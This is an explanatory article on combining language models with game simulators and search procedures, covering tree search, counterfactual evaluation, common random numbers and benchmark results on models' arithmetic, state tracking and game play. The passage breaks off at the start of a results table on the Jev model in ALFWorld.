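# Search and counterfactual evaluation around a language model with a game simulator

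## How a language model, a simulator and a search procedure fit together

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one word or part of a word at a time. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop by which such a model plays a game. A perception interface turns what the game shows into something the model can read, the model writes a reply, and an action interface translates the reply into a command. The command changes the game, and the loop repeats. No part of this loop has to work out what a move leads to before the model chooses it. The model may try to do so in the text it writes before answering, but its arithmetic and its application of the rules are then only as reliable as that text.

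Search with a simulator moves this work to ordinary software. A simulator, or game engine, is a program that takes a game state and an action and returns the next state under the game's rules. A search procedure decides which actions to run through the simulator, how many turns ahead to go, and how to use the results to choose a move. The idea is much older than language models. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), a backgammon paper that first appeared in 1997, traces it back at least to Claude Shannon's 1950 article on programming a computer to play chess.

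### States, actions and values

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of any problem that involves a sequence of choices. Li (2025) uses it in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* to describe games, web browsing and written reasoning in the same terms. A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, that includes the position of every piece and whose turn it is. An *action* is a move that the rules allow in that state. The *transition*, written T(s′ | s, a), is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In chess, an action leads to one certain next state, while in a game with dice it can lead to several. A *reward* is a number attached to the outcome, very often 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

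A *policy* is any rule for choosing an action in a given state. A language model that takes a description of the state and returns a move is a policy, and so is choosing moves at random. The *value* of a state is the reward a player can expect from that state onward, and it depends on the player's policy. For example, the same chess position has a higher value for a grandmaster than for a beginner. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value is the probability of winning.

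A *game tree* represents the ways a game can continue. Its root is the current state, and each branch is an available action that leads to a new state, which has branches of its own unless the game has ended. *Tree search* means exploring the tree from the root and carrying the scores of the furthest states back to the first move. With 20 legal moves at every turn, there are 160,000 possible sequences of four moves, so most programs explore only part of the tree. They work within a *search budget*, a limit on the simulations, states or model calls they may use for one decision.

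### Proposing, simulating, evaluating

To choose a move by looking ahead, a system has to propose actions worth considering, simulate what each one leads to, and evaluate the results. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulators that work in text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the "propose–simulate–score" pattern. The part that suggests actions is the *proposer*, and the part that scores a state or an action is the *evaluator*, also called a value function or discriminator.

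A language model can fill any of the three roles, and papers do not always specify which ones it fills. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) uses a language model in a tree search and defines only how the search generates new states and how it evaluates them. Generating a state there includes both suggesting an action and computing its result. Combining these two steps matters little in written reasoning because, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, the environment is just the growing text, so the next state is the old text plus one more line. It matters much more in a game, because a language model can write "the enemy now has 18 health" whether or not it is true, while a simulator returns 18 only if the rules give 18.

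*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that searches over text. The model writes several possible next steps and rates the partial solutions they make, and a simple search keeps the best. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) repeatedly simulates branches that look good or that it has hardly explored. *One-step lookahead*, the simplest form, runs each available action once in the simulator and compares the results. The methods divide the three jobs as follows.

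| | Proposes actions | Simulates results | Evaluates results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model playing alone | The model | The model, if it looks ahead at all | The model |
| One-step lookahead | The rules, which list every legal action | The simulator, one turn deep | The model or a scoring formula |
| Tree of Thoughts | The model | The model, by writing the next step | The model |
| MCTS over an engine | The search, often with suggestions from the model | The engine, many times and many turns deep | The outcomes of simulated games, or a model's estimate |

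Whether a decision needs simulation depends partly on how it is presented. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) define the distinction in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, where Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option on a list. A decision needs only evaluation if the input contains enough information to judge the right option. It depends on simulation if finding the right option takes a prediction that the input does not contain. Once code adds that prediction to the input, the same decision needs only evaluation.

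### A fight with two attacks

In one example, a player with 25 health faces an enemy with 40. After each of the player's attacks, the enemy strikes back for 15 damage if it is still alive. The player would survive the first strike with 10 health but die from the second, so the player must win within two attacks. Each attack can be strong, which does 45 damage and hits 70% of the time, or weak, which does 22 damage and always hits.

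A quick way to compare the two attacks is by expected damage, which is the damage multiplied by the chance of hitting. This is 0.7 × 45 = 31.5 for the strong attack and 22 for the weak one, so the strong attack looks much better. It still looks better if damage is capped at the enemy's 40 health, since 0.7 × 40 = 28.

Tree search works backwards from the end of the fight. Suppose the player opens with the weak attack. The enemy drops to 18 health and strikes back, leaving the player with 10. A second weak attack does 22 damage, so it is certain to win, while a strong attack here would win only 70% of the time. The best continuation is therefore worth 1, and so is opening with the weak attack.

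If the player opens with the strong attack instead, it hits and ends the fight 70% of the time. A miss leaves the player at 10 health and the enemy at 40. From there, a weak attack cannot win, and another strong attack wins 70% of the time. Opening with the strong attack is therefore worth at most 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the search picks the weak attack.

The value of a state in which the player moves next is V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The sum averages over the possible random outcomes of each action, and the maximum is taken over the player's actions. The four possible plans rank as follows.

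| First attack, then second if needed | Expected damage of the two attacks added up | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, strong | 63 | 91% |
| Strong, weak | 53.5 | 70% |
| Weak, strong | 53.5 | 70% |
| Weak, weak | 44 | 100% |

The search needs both the right depth and the right quantity to score. Here, the plan with the least expected damage is the only one that always wins, so looking two turns ahead would not have helped a program that still scored plans by expected damage. It would have compared 63 with 44 and favored the strong attack even more than before.

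The enemy in this fight has no decisions to make. When an opponent does, the usual rule is *minimax*, which assumes the opponent will choose whatever hurts the player most. The search takes the highest value among the branches at the player's turns and the lowest at the opponent's. If the enemy could choose a blow of 25 instead of 15, the player could not survive the first exchange. The weak opening would then be worth 0 and the strong one 0.7, so the strong opening would become the better choice.

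Working out every branch is easy with two attacks and two turns. In a longer game, a program may instead use *rollouts*, which are simulated continuations from a state to the end of the game or to a set depth. For each candidate action, Tesauro and Galperin use a fixed policy to play out the game many times with new dice rolls, then average the outcomes. They choose the action with the best average. When playing to the end takes too long, they stop each rollout after a few steps and use an evaluator to score the position reached.

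The fixed policy can determine whether the program chooses the right opening. If the policy attacks at random, the weak opening wins 85% of rollouts on average and the strong opening 80.5%. The program then chooses correctly, but it needs several hundred rollouts of each opening to distinguish the two averages. If the policy always attacks weakly, the averages are 100% and 70%. If it always attacks strongly, the weak opening wins 70% and the strong one 91%, so the program chooses the wrong opening however many rollouts it runs. This happens because the rollouts depart from the policy only on the first move, while the winning line needs two weak attacks in a row. Full tree search finds that line because it also varies the second move.

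### Counterfactual evaluation

The comparison between 1 and 0.91 is a *counterfactual evaluation*, an estimate of what would follow from an action that the player did not take or has not yet taken, starting from the same state. Using the same state makes the comparison fair, and a simulator makes this easy. A player in a real fight gets only one attempt, but a program can copy the state, try the strong attack on one copy and the weak attack on another, and then discard both.

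Papers differ on whether counterfactual evaluation happens before or after a move. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) uses "counterfactual evaluation" for comparing candidate moves by the future states they lead to, which is the sense needed for planning. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which builds a memory for language agents, the question is what would have happened if the agent had taken an edited version of an action that failed. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) lists both kinds and a third, in which the action stays the same but the outside circumstances differ.

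The player can ask all of these questions in the fight. Before the first attack, they can ask how each opening would turn out. After a strong attack misses, they can ask whether the weak attack would have led to a win, which it would have. They can also ask what would have happened with the same strong attack but another roll of the dice.

Counterfactual evaluation also separates the quality of a decision from the luck in its outcome. The strong opening wins immediately seven times in ten, so a player who judged the choice by its result would usually conclude that it was right. Running the alternative from the same starting state shows every time that the weak opening was better, with a chance of winning 0.09 higher.

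### Three ways to choose the wrong attack

A language model playing this fight alone could settle on the strong attack for quite different reasons.

The language model could make an *arithmetic error*. It gets the rules right and plans two weak attacks, but it adds 22 and 22 to get 34, predicts that the enemy will survive, and drops the plan.

The model could make a *wrong prediction*, where its arithmetic is correct but it is mistaken about what an action does. For example, it may overlook the 30% chance of a miss and expect 45 damage to finish the enemy in one turn. Careful subtraction can't fix this error, because the attack may miss and do no damage.

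Or it could look ahead over *too short a horizon*. After one turn, the strong attack has killed the enemy with probability 0.7 and the weak attack with probability 0. Both figures are right, but the weak attack's advantage only appears a turn later.

The chosen move is the same in all three cases, so the move alone does not reveal which error produced it. A calculator corrects the first error. An exact simulator corrects the first and the second, provided that it reports the possible outcomes with their probabilities or runs the action many times; a single run that happens to hit would make the kill look certain. Even a perfect simulator does not correct the third error if the program simulates only one turn. Correcting that error requires either searching a turn deeper or using a better evaluator, one that can recognise 10 health against 18 as a won position without playing it out.

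*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* arranges such failures in levels, where carrying out a strategy depends on evaluating the future, which in turn depends on simulating states reliably. It also describes a failure that is easy to miss in a model's written reasoning. An agent can correctly state that it should compare moves by their consequences, then choose a move that no correct comparison would favour. In the fight, a model might write "I should check whether two weak attacks are enough" and then use a strong attack without checking.

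### Where the simulator comes from

An *exact simulator*, the kind discussed so far, is a program that carries out the real rules. A *learned simulator* is a model that predicts the next state instead of computing it from the rules, so its output can be plausible but false. A *code world model* is a simulator that a language model has written as code. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the language model as the author of the world model.

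Such code runs the same way every time, but it can be consistently wrong. Suppose the language model misreads the rules and writes a program in which the enemy strikes before each of the player's attacks. The player falls to 10 health, attacks once, and dies before the second attack. In that program the strong attack wins 70% of the time and the weak attack never wins, so even a flawless search would recommend the strong one.

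## What language models get wrong when they calculate and track a game

A model playing the fight with two attacks could add incorrectly, misapply a rule or look too few turns ahead. Researchers have tested abilities like these separately and found that models are much better at some than at others.

### Arithmetic and the Game of 24

*Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025) introduced a test that separates calculation from search, with 100 problems in four sets of 25. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) later extended it to newer models. One set covers basic arithmetic, such as 79/13, and another covers powers, logarithms and complex numbers. In a third, the model has to decide whether numbers of up to 54 digits are prime. The last set is the Game of 24, a puzzle that Yao and colleagues also used to test Tree of Thoughts. The player has to make 24 from four given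 numbers, using each number once and only the four basic arithmetic operations. For 2, 4, 6 and 6, one answer is (6 + 2 − 4) × 6.

Rahman tested five systems three times each around New Year 2025: OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Microsoft's Copilot. All of them scored at least 86% on basic arithmetic, and most of their mistakes there were lost decimal places. The lowest score was that high partly because Rahman had already dropped three models, including ChatGPT 4o, that scored below 80% in a preliminary round. The systems had more trouble with the second set, which included less common operations such as raising 400 to the power of 0.23. The two OpenAI models stayed above 80% on that set, while the other three scored between 53% and 64%.

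The Game of 24 needs only the operations in the first set, yet o1 solved only 73% of the puzzles and every other system solved fewer than half. The most common error was saying that a puzzle had no solution, although every puzzle had one. Models also left out a number, used one twice, or gave an expression that did not equal 24.

Harder puzzles widened the gap. When Rahman gave o1 another 25 puzzles, its score fell to 27%. In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra compared an easier and a harder set on three newer reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer. OpenAI's o3 fell from 85% to 22%, DeepSeek R1 from 62% to 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 86% to 65%. These percentages are rough because three of the 25 harder puzzles appear twice in the list, and each model received the whole list in one prompt. After a model called one puzzle impossible, it was more likely to give the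 same answer to later ones. But these problems are too small to explain drops of 21 to 63 points.

The researchers prohibited code in the June tests, and had to switch it off for o3, because a program could have found the answers by trying every possible expression. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, the three gaps between them allow 64 choices of operation, and brackets can group the result in five ways, which makes at most 7,680 expressions. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second, so neither the arithmetic nor the search in this puzzle is any longer a weakness for a model that can run code. A game is harder to hand over to code because the program also needs the rules that turn one state into the next.

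### Updating a state by the rules

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) measures how well models do that job themselves. It uses 35 games written in the Game Description Language, a formal notation that describes a game state as a set of facts and gives logical rules for deriving the next state. For example, one rule might make a square empty when a player moves a piece off it. A fact disappears unless a rule renews it. A program can execute these rules exactly, so the researchers could check every answer.

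The February 2026 study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks: giving the state that follows one move, listing every legal action, giving the state after five specified moves from the start of the game, and choosing five legal moves and giving the state they lead to. The table shows how often each model's answer was exactly right, averaged over all the games.

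| Model | Next state | All legal actions | State after five given moves | Five moves of its own, with the resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

Applying one known move was the easiest task for every model. Listing all the possible moves was harder, especially in chess, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right next position 85% of the time but a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15% of the time. A search program needs this list at every position it explores, because it cannot consider a move missing from the list.

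Wrong answers often contained only small errors. After five chess moves, the positions Gemini 2.5 Pro gave shared 99.3% of their facts with the correct positions on average, but only 65% matched exactly. Even a small error can matter a lot, because one misplaced piece may decide whether a king is in check.

Some errors came from the models' general knowledge. In a farming game, the written rules let players keep goods that, by common sense, they should lose. When asked, Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out that the rules for losing them were missing, but it applied those rules anyway when it simulated the game. In small versions of checkers, models kept listing the white squares after the first turn, although no rule carries them forward. In another game, they proposed diagonal moves that the rules do not allow.

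The models did better when the rules used familiar words. Świechowski and colleagues repeated the five-move test after replacing the names in the rules, without changing the logic of the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exact answers fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings and to 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words, while GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 38.9% to 7.9% and 1.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still follow rules in an unfamiliar vocabulary, though less reliably, while GPT-OSS 120B mostly could not.

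### How small errors compound

If a model updates a state correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n updates in a row right with probability pⁿ. A model that is accurate on each step can therefore be inaccurate over a long sequence. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of making 50 updates without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Accuracy per step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
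|---|---|---|---|
| 95.6% | 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

Real errors are not independent. The next table shows how much this matters in game simulation by comparing each model's measured accuracy after five moves with the accuracy the formula predicts from its performance on one move.

| Model | One move | Five moves, predicted | Five moves, measured |
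|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 79.9% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 40.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 34.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 0.3% | 13.3% |

Three of the models did better than the formula predicts, probably because their errors cluster in difficult games. Suppose a model is perfect in half the games and 60% accurate per step in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 80%, so the formula predicts 33% after five steps. The true average is 54%, because the easy games stay at 100%.

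Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than predicted, partly because the five-move test began at the start of the game, so the model first had to derive the opening state from the rules. Notation errors also lowered its score. In the game battlebrushes, it fell from 95% after one move to 30% after five, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100%. Every failed answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro received zero, the score for output that the checking program cannot read. Świechowski and colleagues report that the model repeatedly recognized the right facts in this game but wrote them with the wrong syntax.

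Compounding errors are most harmful when a model looks ahead. During a match, the game software can send the model the correct state every turn, so a mistake about one position need not carry over to the next. When the model works through possible moves and replies in its own text, nothing corrects the position it imagines after each move.

### Changed payoffs

A player can know the state perfectly and still choose badly by misjudging what the outcomes are worth. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues looked for this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (March 2026) by altering two games familiar from the models' training data. "Counterfactual" here refers to the altered game, not to an untried move. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

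In the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The altered version keeps those names but takes its payoffs from another classic game, the stag hunt. A player receives these points in each round:

| | Original, opponent cooperates | Original, opponent defects | Altered, opponent cooperates | Altered, opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
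| Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Defect | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In a single round of the original game, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. In the altered game, the better choice depends on q, the probability that the opponent cooperates. Cooperating earns 1 + 5q on average and defecting earns 2 + 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above one third.

When the payoffs changed, many of the models moved toward cooperation over 16 rounds and often came close to the maximum score, though several began with the safer choice and switched late. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious and often missed the higher payoff. When the researchers kept the original payoffs and only renamed the actions, the stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large adapted more slowly and less consistently.

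The same models were also the least cooperative in the original game. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama 3.3 cooperated with copies of themselves in every round and scored 64 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 averaged between 31 and 49. Georgousis and colleagues take this as a sign that more reasoning can hinder play. But this result is weak evidence of a miscalculation, because defection is the better choice in any one round.

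The second game was rock-paper-scissors with the stakes tripled when rock meets paper. Many models still chose the three moves about equally often. That strategy is unbeatable in the ordinary game, but in this version an opponent who always plays paper gains an average of two thirds of a point per round against it, or 16 points over the study's 24 rounds. The unbeatable strategy here is to play rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%.

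Even a player who notices the change can easily get that answer wrong. The extra weight belongs on scissors, which beats paper and whose own stakes have not changed. The obvious adjustment, though, is to play more paper, which can now win three points, and Georgousis and colleagues count a shift toward higher-scoring moves as a sign of adaptation. When a model plays a copy of itself, total scores do not distinguish good play from bad, since two perfect players also average zero. How often the model chooses each move is better evidence.

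Changing the story around a game can also shift a model's choices, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Same Game, Different Story* (July 2026), Mousavi Davoudi found that presenting a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. A program that looks up the payoffs returns the same numbers for both stories.

Longer reasoning helps with only some of these errors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares six models with human players in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. Reasoning models did better than general ones when analysis alone could identify the best move, but they struggled to infer an opponent's strategy and adapt to it. A system that uses a calculator to recompute payoffs still needs a model of the opponent to predict the opponent's moves.

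### Playing without a search program in late 2026

The arithmetic and simulation tests used models that are several generations old as of December 2026. More recent evidence comes from Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind on which language models play one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports results for models available in February. The models had no tools. In chess, each received the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that proposed an illegal move was told only that the move was invalid, and it lost the game after four failed attempts in one turn.

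The strongest models rarely made illegal moves. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led the chess ranking, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average. At 40 moves per player, that is less than one retry in 200 moves. GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten. In error-prone games, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half, where memorized openings probably help. Later, a common mistake was to leave the king in check.

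Playing legally is only a small part of playing well. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues evaluated the games with Stockfish, a conventional chess program, the models played about equally well in the opening but differed more in the middle of the game.

Newer models play much better. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 models on the same platform, with chess results up to November 11, 2026. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. The table lists some of the models. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes or writes.

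| Model | Chess rating | Tokens per turn | Expected score of Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 16,255 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 11,455 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 6,684 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | 2,993 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 2,231 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1215 | 8,727 | 92% |
| o3 | 931 | 19,572 | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 844 | 29,989 | 99% |
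| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 7,244 | over 99.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview was nearly level with the leader in the February field, and Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score against it is now 92%. The scale sets the weakest model's rating to zero, so a rating of 1648 is not equivalent to a human player's 1648 and can't be used to predict how the model would do against Stockfish.

Models that use more reasoning tokens do not reliably play better. Claude Fable 5.2 used about a ninth as many per turn as o3 and was rated 384 points higher. A closer comparison, between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gives some support to longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5 won in every board game except chess while using 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn. GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker and bargaining, where it used more than twice as many as Claude Opus 5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the extra reasoning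 may not explain these results.

Skill at one game also transfers poorly to another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten of the February models play two-player poker, about 180,000 hands each, and replayed every deal with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2, which ranked fourth in chess, won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best at chess, lost 15.2 per 100 hands. It played too cautiously, folding its big blind 44% of the time when the opponent raised.

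## Comparing actions by running each one in the simulator

The models in Game Arena had to work out in their own text what each move would lead to. In one-step lookahead, a program does this for the model. It runs each legal action in a separate copy of the current state, then shows the model each action with its result, and the model picks one.

Yang and colleagues compared actions this way in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player carries out household tasks with commands such as "go to drawer 1". Their Python code could not copy the game's state directly, so they copied the whole running program once for each available command. Each copy ran its command, sent back the game's reply, the commands available afterwards and whether the task was complete, and then shut down. To check that this left the real game untouched, they ran a player with a fixed random seed with and without the lookahead,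 and the games were identical. The predicted replies matched the real ones at every step.

Some systems shorten the list of legal actions before predicting their results. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a planner in which a language model picks K promising actions, a second model predicts the state after each, and the first model then chooses among the pairs of action and prediction. That takes K + 2 model calls per turn, or seven when K is 5, compared with one for an agent that acts without planning. An exact simulator would replace the K prediction calls with ordinary computation. Running every legal action also removes the call that shortens the list, and with it the risk of dropping the best move.

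### What to write beside each option

The list of results can leave out what matters even when the simulator computes everything correctly. In the fight with two attacks, the result of opening with the weak attack is "enemy 18 health, you 10". This position is won because another weak attack does 22 damage, but the model has to supply that fact itself. A better entry would add that another weak attack would finish the enemy.

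The same gap appeared in ALFWorld. In one game, the task is to put a clean butterknife in a drawer, and the player is holding a dirty one. The right command is to go to the sink, but the game's reply only lists the sink's contents, such as a lettuce, with no mention of washing. Yang and colleagues therefore added to each result the commands that the action would newly make possible, which for the sink included cleaning the knife. When Jev, the model that returns a probability for each listed option, saw only the commands, it gave the drawer 60% and the sink 17%. With the fuller results, it gave the drawer 7% and the sink 83%.

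Listing new commands shows part of the next turn without the extra work of simulating it. The researchers also tagged any result identical to a reply the game had already printed, to show Jev when a command would only repeat an earlier visit.

The simulated results can cover more than one turn. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), the model reads a table of branches, each several steps long, and chooses one action or a short sequence of actions. *Mind-Studio* keeps this model fixed and changes only the program that produces the table, so differences in play reflect the quality of the lookahead.

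### Averages and repeated runs

An action's outcome is harder to predict when it depends on chance, but if there are only a few possible outcomes, the program can list them all with their probabilities. The strong attack, for example, has a 70% chance of killing the enemy and leaving the player with 25 health, and a 30% chance of leaving the enemy with 40 health and the player with 10.

It is tempting to shorten this to an average, but the average can mislead.

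| Opening attack | Enemy's average health afterwards | Player's average health afterwards | Chance of winning with the best second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 | 20.5 | 91% |
| Weak | 18 | 10 | 100% |

The strong attack looks better on both averages, although only the weak attack always wins. No fight reaches the state with 12 and 20.5 health. A weak attack would win from that state for certain, so evaluating it hides the 9% of fights that the strong opening loses. The program should evaluate each outcome first and then average the values.

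When there are too many outcomes to list, the program can run each action many times and average the results. Suppose the true average results of two actions differ by δ, and the difference between one run of each has variance s². After about 4s²/δ² runs of each action, the gap δ is twice the standard error of its estimate, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to tell the actions apart.

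Noise also inflates the estimate for the top-scoring action, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a similar effect in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players give their orders at the same time. A language model predicted the board after each candidate plan, and the agent chose the plan with the best prediction. When the model was not given the other players' orders, the agent gained almost nothing from considering more candidates, though the predicted gain of its chosen plan kept rising. More candidates did help when the model was given everyone's orders. The errors in Diplomacy came from the model's predictions instead of dice, but picking the highest score favors overestimates from either source.

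### The same random draws for every option

If one action happens to get good rolls and another gets bad ones, the comparison partly measures luck. The usual remedy is *common random numbers*, which means giving every action the same random draws. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, set out why this works. Suppose a program runs actions A and B in M pairs and averages the difference between their results. The variance of that average is

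(1/M) × [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)].

Using the same random draws for both actions makes the estimate of their difference more precise. A lucky roll then usually helps both actions, so their covariance is positive, whereas it is zero with separate draws.

In the fight, if the player always uses the strong attack on the second turn, the strong opening wins 91% of the time and the weak one 70%. With separate rolls for each plan, the variance of the difference is 0.29, and the program needs about 26 pairs of runs for the difference in win rates to reach two standard errors. If both plans use the same roll on the second turn, the variance falls to 0.17 and about 15 pairs are enough. With shared rolls, the strong opening wins whenever the weak one does, so every pair with different results favors the strong opening. With separate rolls, nearly one in five pairs with different results favors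 the weak opening.

Using the same random draws for each action makes the comparison less noisy only if luck tends to affect the actions in the same way. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) finds a benefit in simulations of an economy when results under the same seed are positively correlated, and none when they are uncorrelated. If rolls that help one action tend to hurt the other, the covariance is negative and sharing draws makes the comparison noisier.

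Starting every copy from the same seed does not guarantee that the draws match. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each random event in the game takes the next number. Suppose a strong attack and the enemy's strike each need a roll to hit, but a weak attack always hits. After a strong attack, the enemy's strike uses the second number in the sequence. After a weak attack, it uses the first. The enemy may then hit in one copy and miss in the other only because the strikes used different numbers. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic. The vaccine protects nobody, but checking whether it worked uses up random numbers, which changes who falls ill later.

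The simulator can compute each random draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "enemy's strike, turn 1". The same event then gets the same number in every copy of the game, whatever happened before it. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) applies this method to language models that use software tools which sometimes fail. The label includes the tool, the record it acts on and the attempt number, but not the wording of the request, so an agent cannot get a different draw by rephrasing.

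Shared draws remove only the luck that comes from the environment. Sakib calls the environment's share of the total variance λ and shows that shared draws multiply the variance of a comparison by 1 − λ, so if λ is one half, half as many runs are enough. The remaining variance comes from the model's own random choices and how they interact with events. When Sakib used the better comparisons to train a small model, they did not clearly speed up learning. With tool failures, the model's final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average, but the results missed the learning targets Sakib had set in advance.

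Some effects are too small to measure even with shared random draws. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates eight firefighting agents and can restore any moment of a fire. The program tried each of one agent's 20 possible actions from the same saved moment and ran the fire to its end each time. Even 256 replays per action were too few to rank the actions, because a single action by one agent has little effect on a fire that can last 100 steps.

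Replaying a single step gave a more useful signal. Moghaddasi ran the step with and without one agent's firefighting, using the same random draw for the fire's spread, and rewarded the agent for the burning it had prevented. Agents trained this way reduced the burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, to 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents that all received the same team reward. The replays also showed that learned evaluators overstated the effects of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42.

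Lookahead also needs fresh random draws. If the copy includes the exact state of the game's random number generator, it will produce the same roll the real game is about to produce, and the player can choose an action already knowing that roll.

### Stating the opponent's move

The October 2026 study by Yang and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of how much a model gains when code supplies the missing prediction. It begins with small games in which Jev and an opponent each choose one of three actions at the same time. Jev can see a table of both players' payoffs for every combination of actions. The state also includes the information that the opponent is rational and knows all the payoffs.

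Jev can follow a simple shortcut in these games, which is to pick the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent chose at random. The researchers call a game "misleading" when the shortcut picks the wrong action. Two of Jev's three actions in one such game look like this:

| Jev's action | Payoff if the opponent plays X | If Y | If Z | Average | Jev's probability from the table alone | Jev's probability when told "Z" |
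|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54 | 2 | 83 | 46.3 | 13% | 96% |
| C | 86 | 85 | 62 | 77.7 | 79% | 4% |

The opponent earns most from Z whatever Jev does, so a rational opponent plays Z. Against Z, Jev earns 83 with B, 62 with C, and 12 with the third action. Jev chose C, the action with the highest average.

Across 90 misleading games, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy was 77% to 93% in games where the shortcut worked, and 100% where one action was best against every possible reply. The number of steps of reasoning about the opponent made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the shortcut. Telling Jev to first reason through the opponent's options raised its accuracy in misleading games only to 37% or 38%. When code supplied the opponent's action, accuracy rose to 98%.

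When asked in a separate call what the opponent would do, Jev was right 90% of the time. But its accuracy in choosing its own action was no higher in games where it had predicted correctly (32%) than in games where it had not (35%). Including Jev's prediction in the next call raised that accuracy to 94%. No simulator supplies the opponent's move in this version, so the gain comes entirely from splitting the decision into two calls.

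When the written prediction was wrong, Jev still followed it, choosing the best reply to the mistaken move in 24 of 26 calls. Jev also relied on a shortcut to make its predictions, usually naming the action with the highest average payoff for the opponent. This was correct in most of the randomly generated games, but in the 17 where it was not, Jev predicted correctly only 55% of the time. The 94% therefore depends partly on how often the shortcut works in the sample.

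These games also don't show that the language model is necessary. Once code has worked out the opponent's move, the only remaining step is to pick the largest of three numbers, which code can also do.

### Showing what each command leads to

ALFWorld is a better test of the model's contribution, because judging a household command takes more than comparing numbers. Yang and colleagues ran Jev on 134 games set in rooms outside ALFWorld's training data, with at most 50 commands per game. They compared three versions of the list of options, running each twice.

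| What Jev saw for each option | Games solved, first run | Games solved, second run | Cleaning tasks solved, first run | Cooling tasks solved, first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
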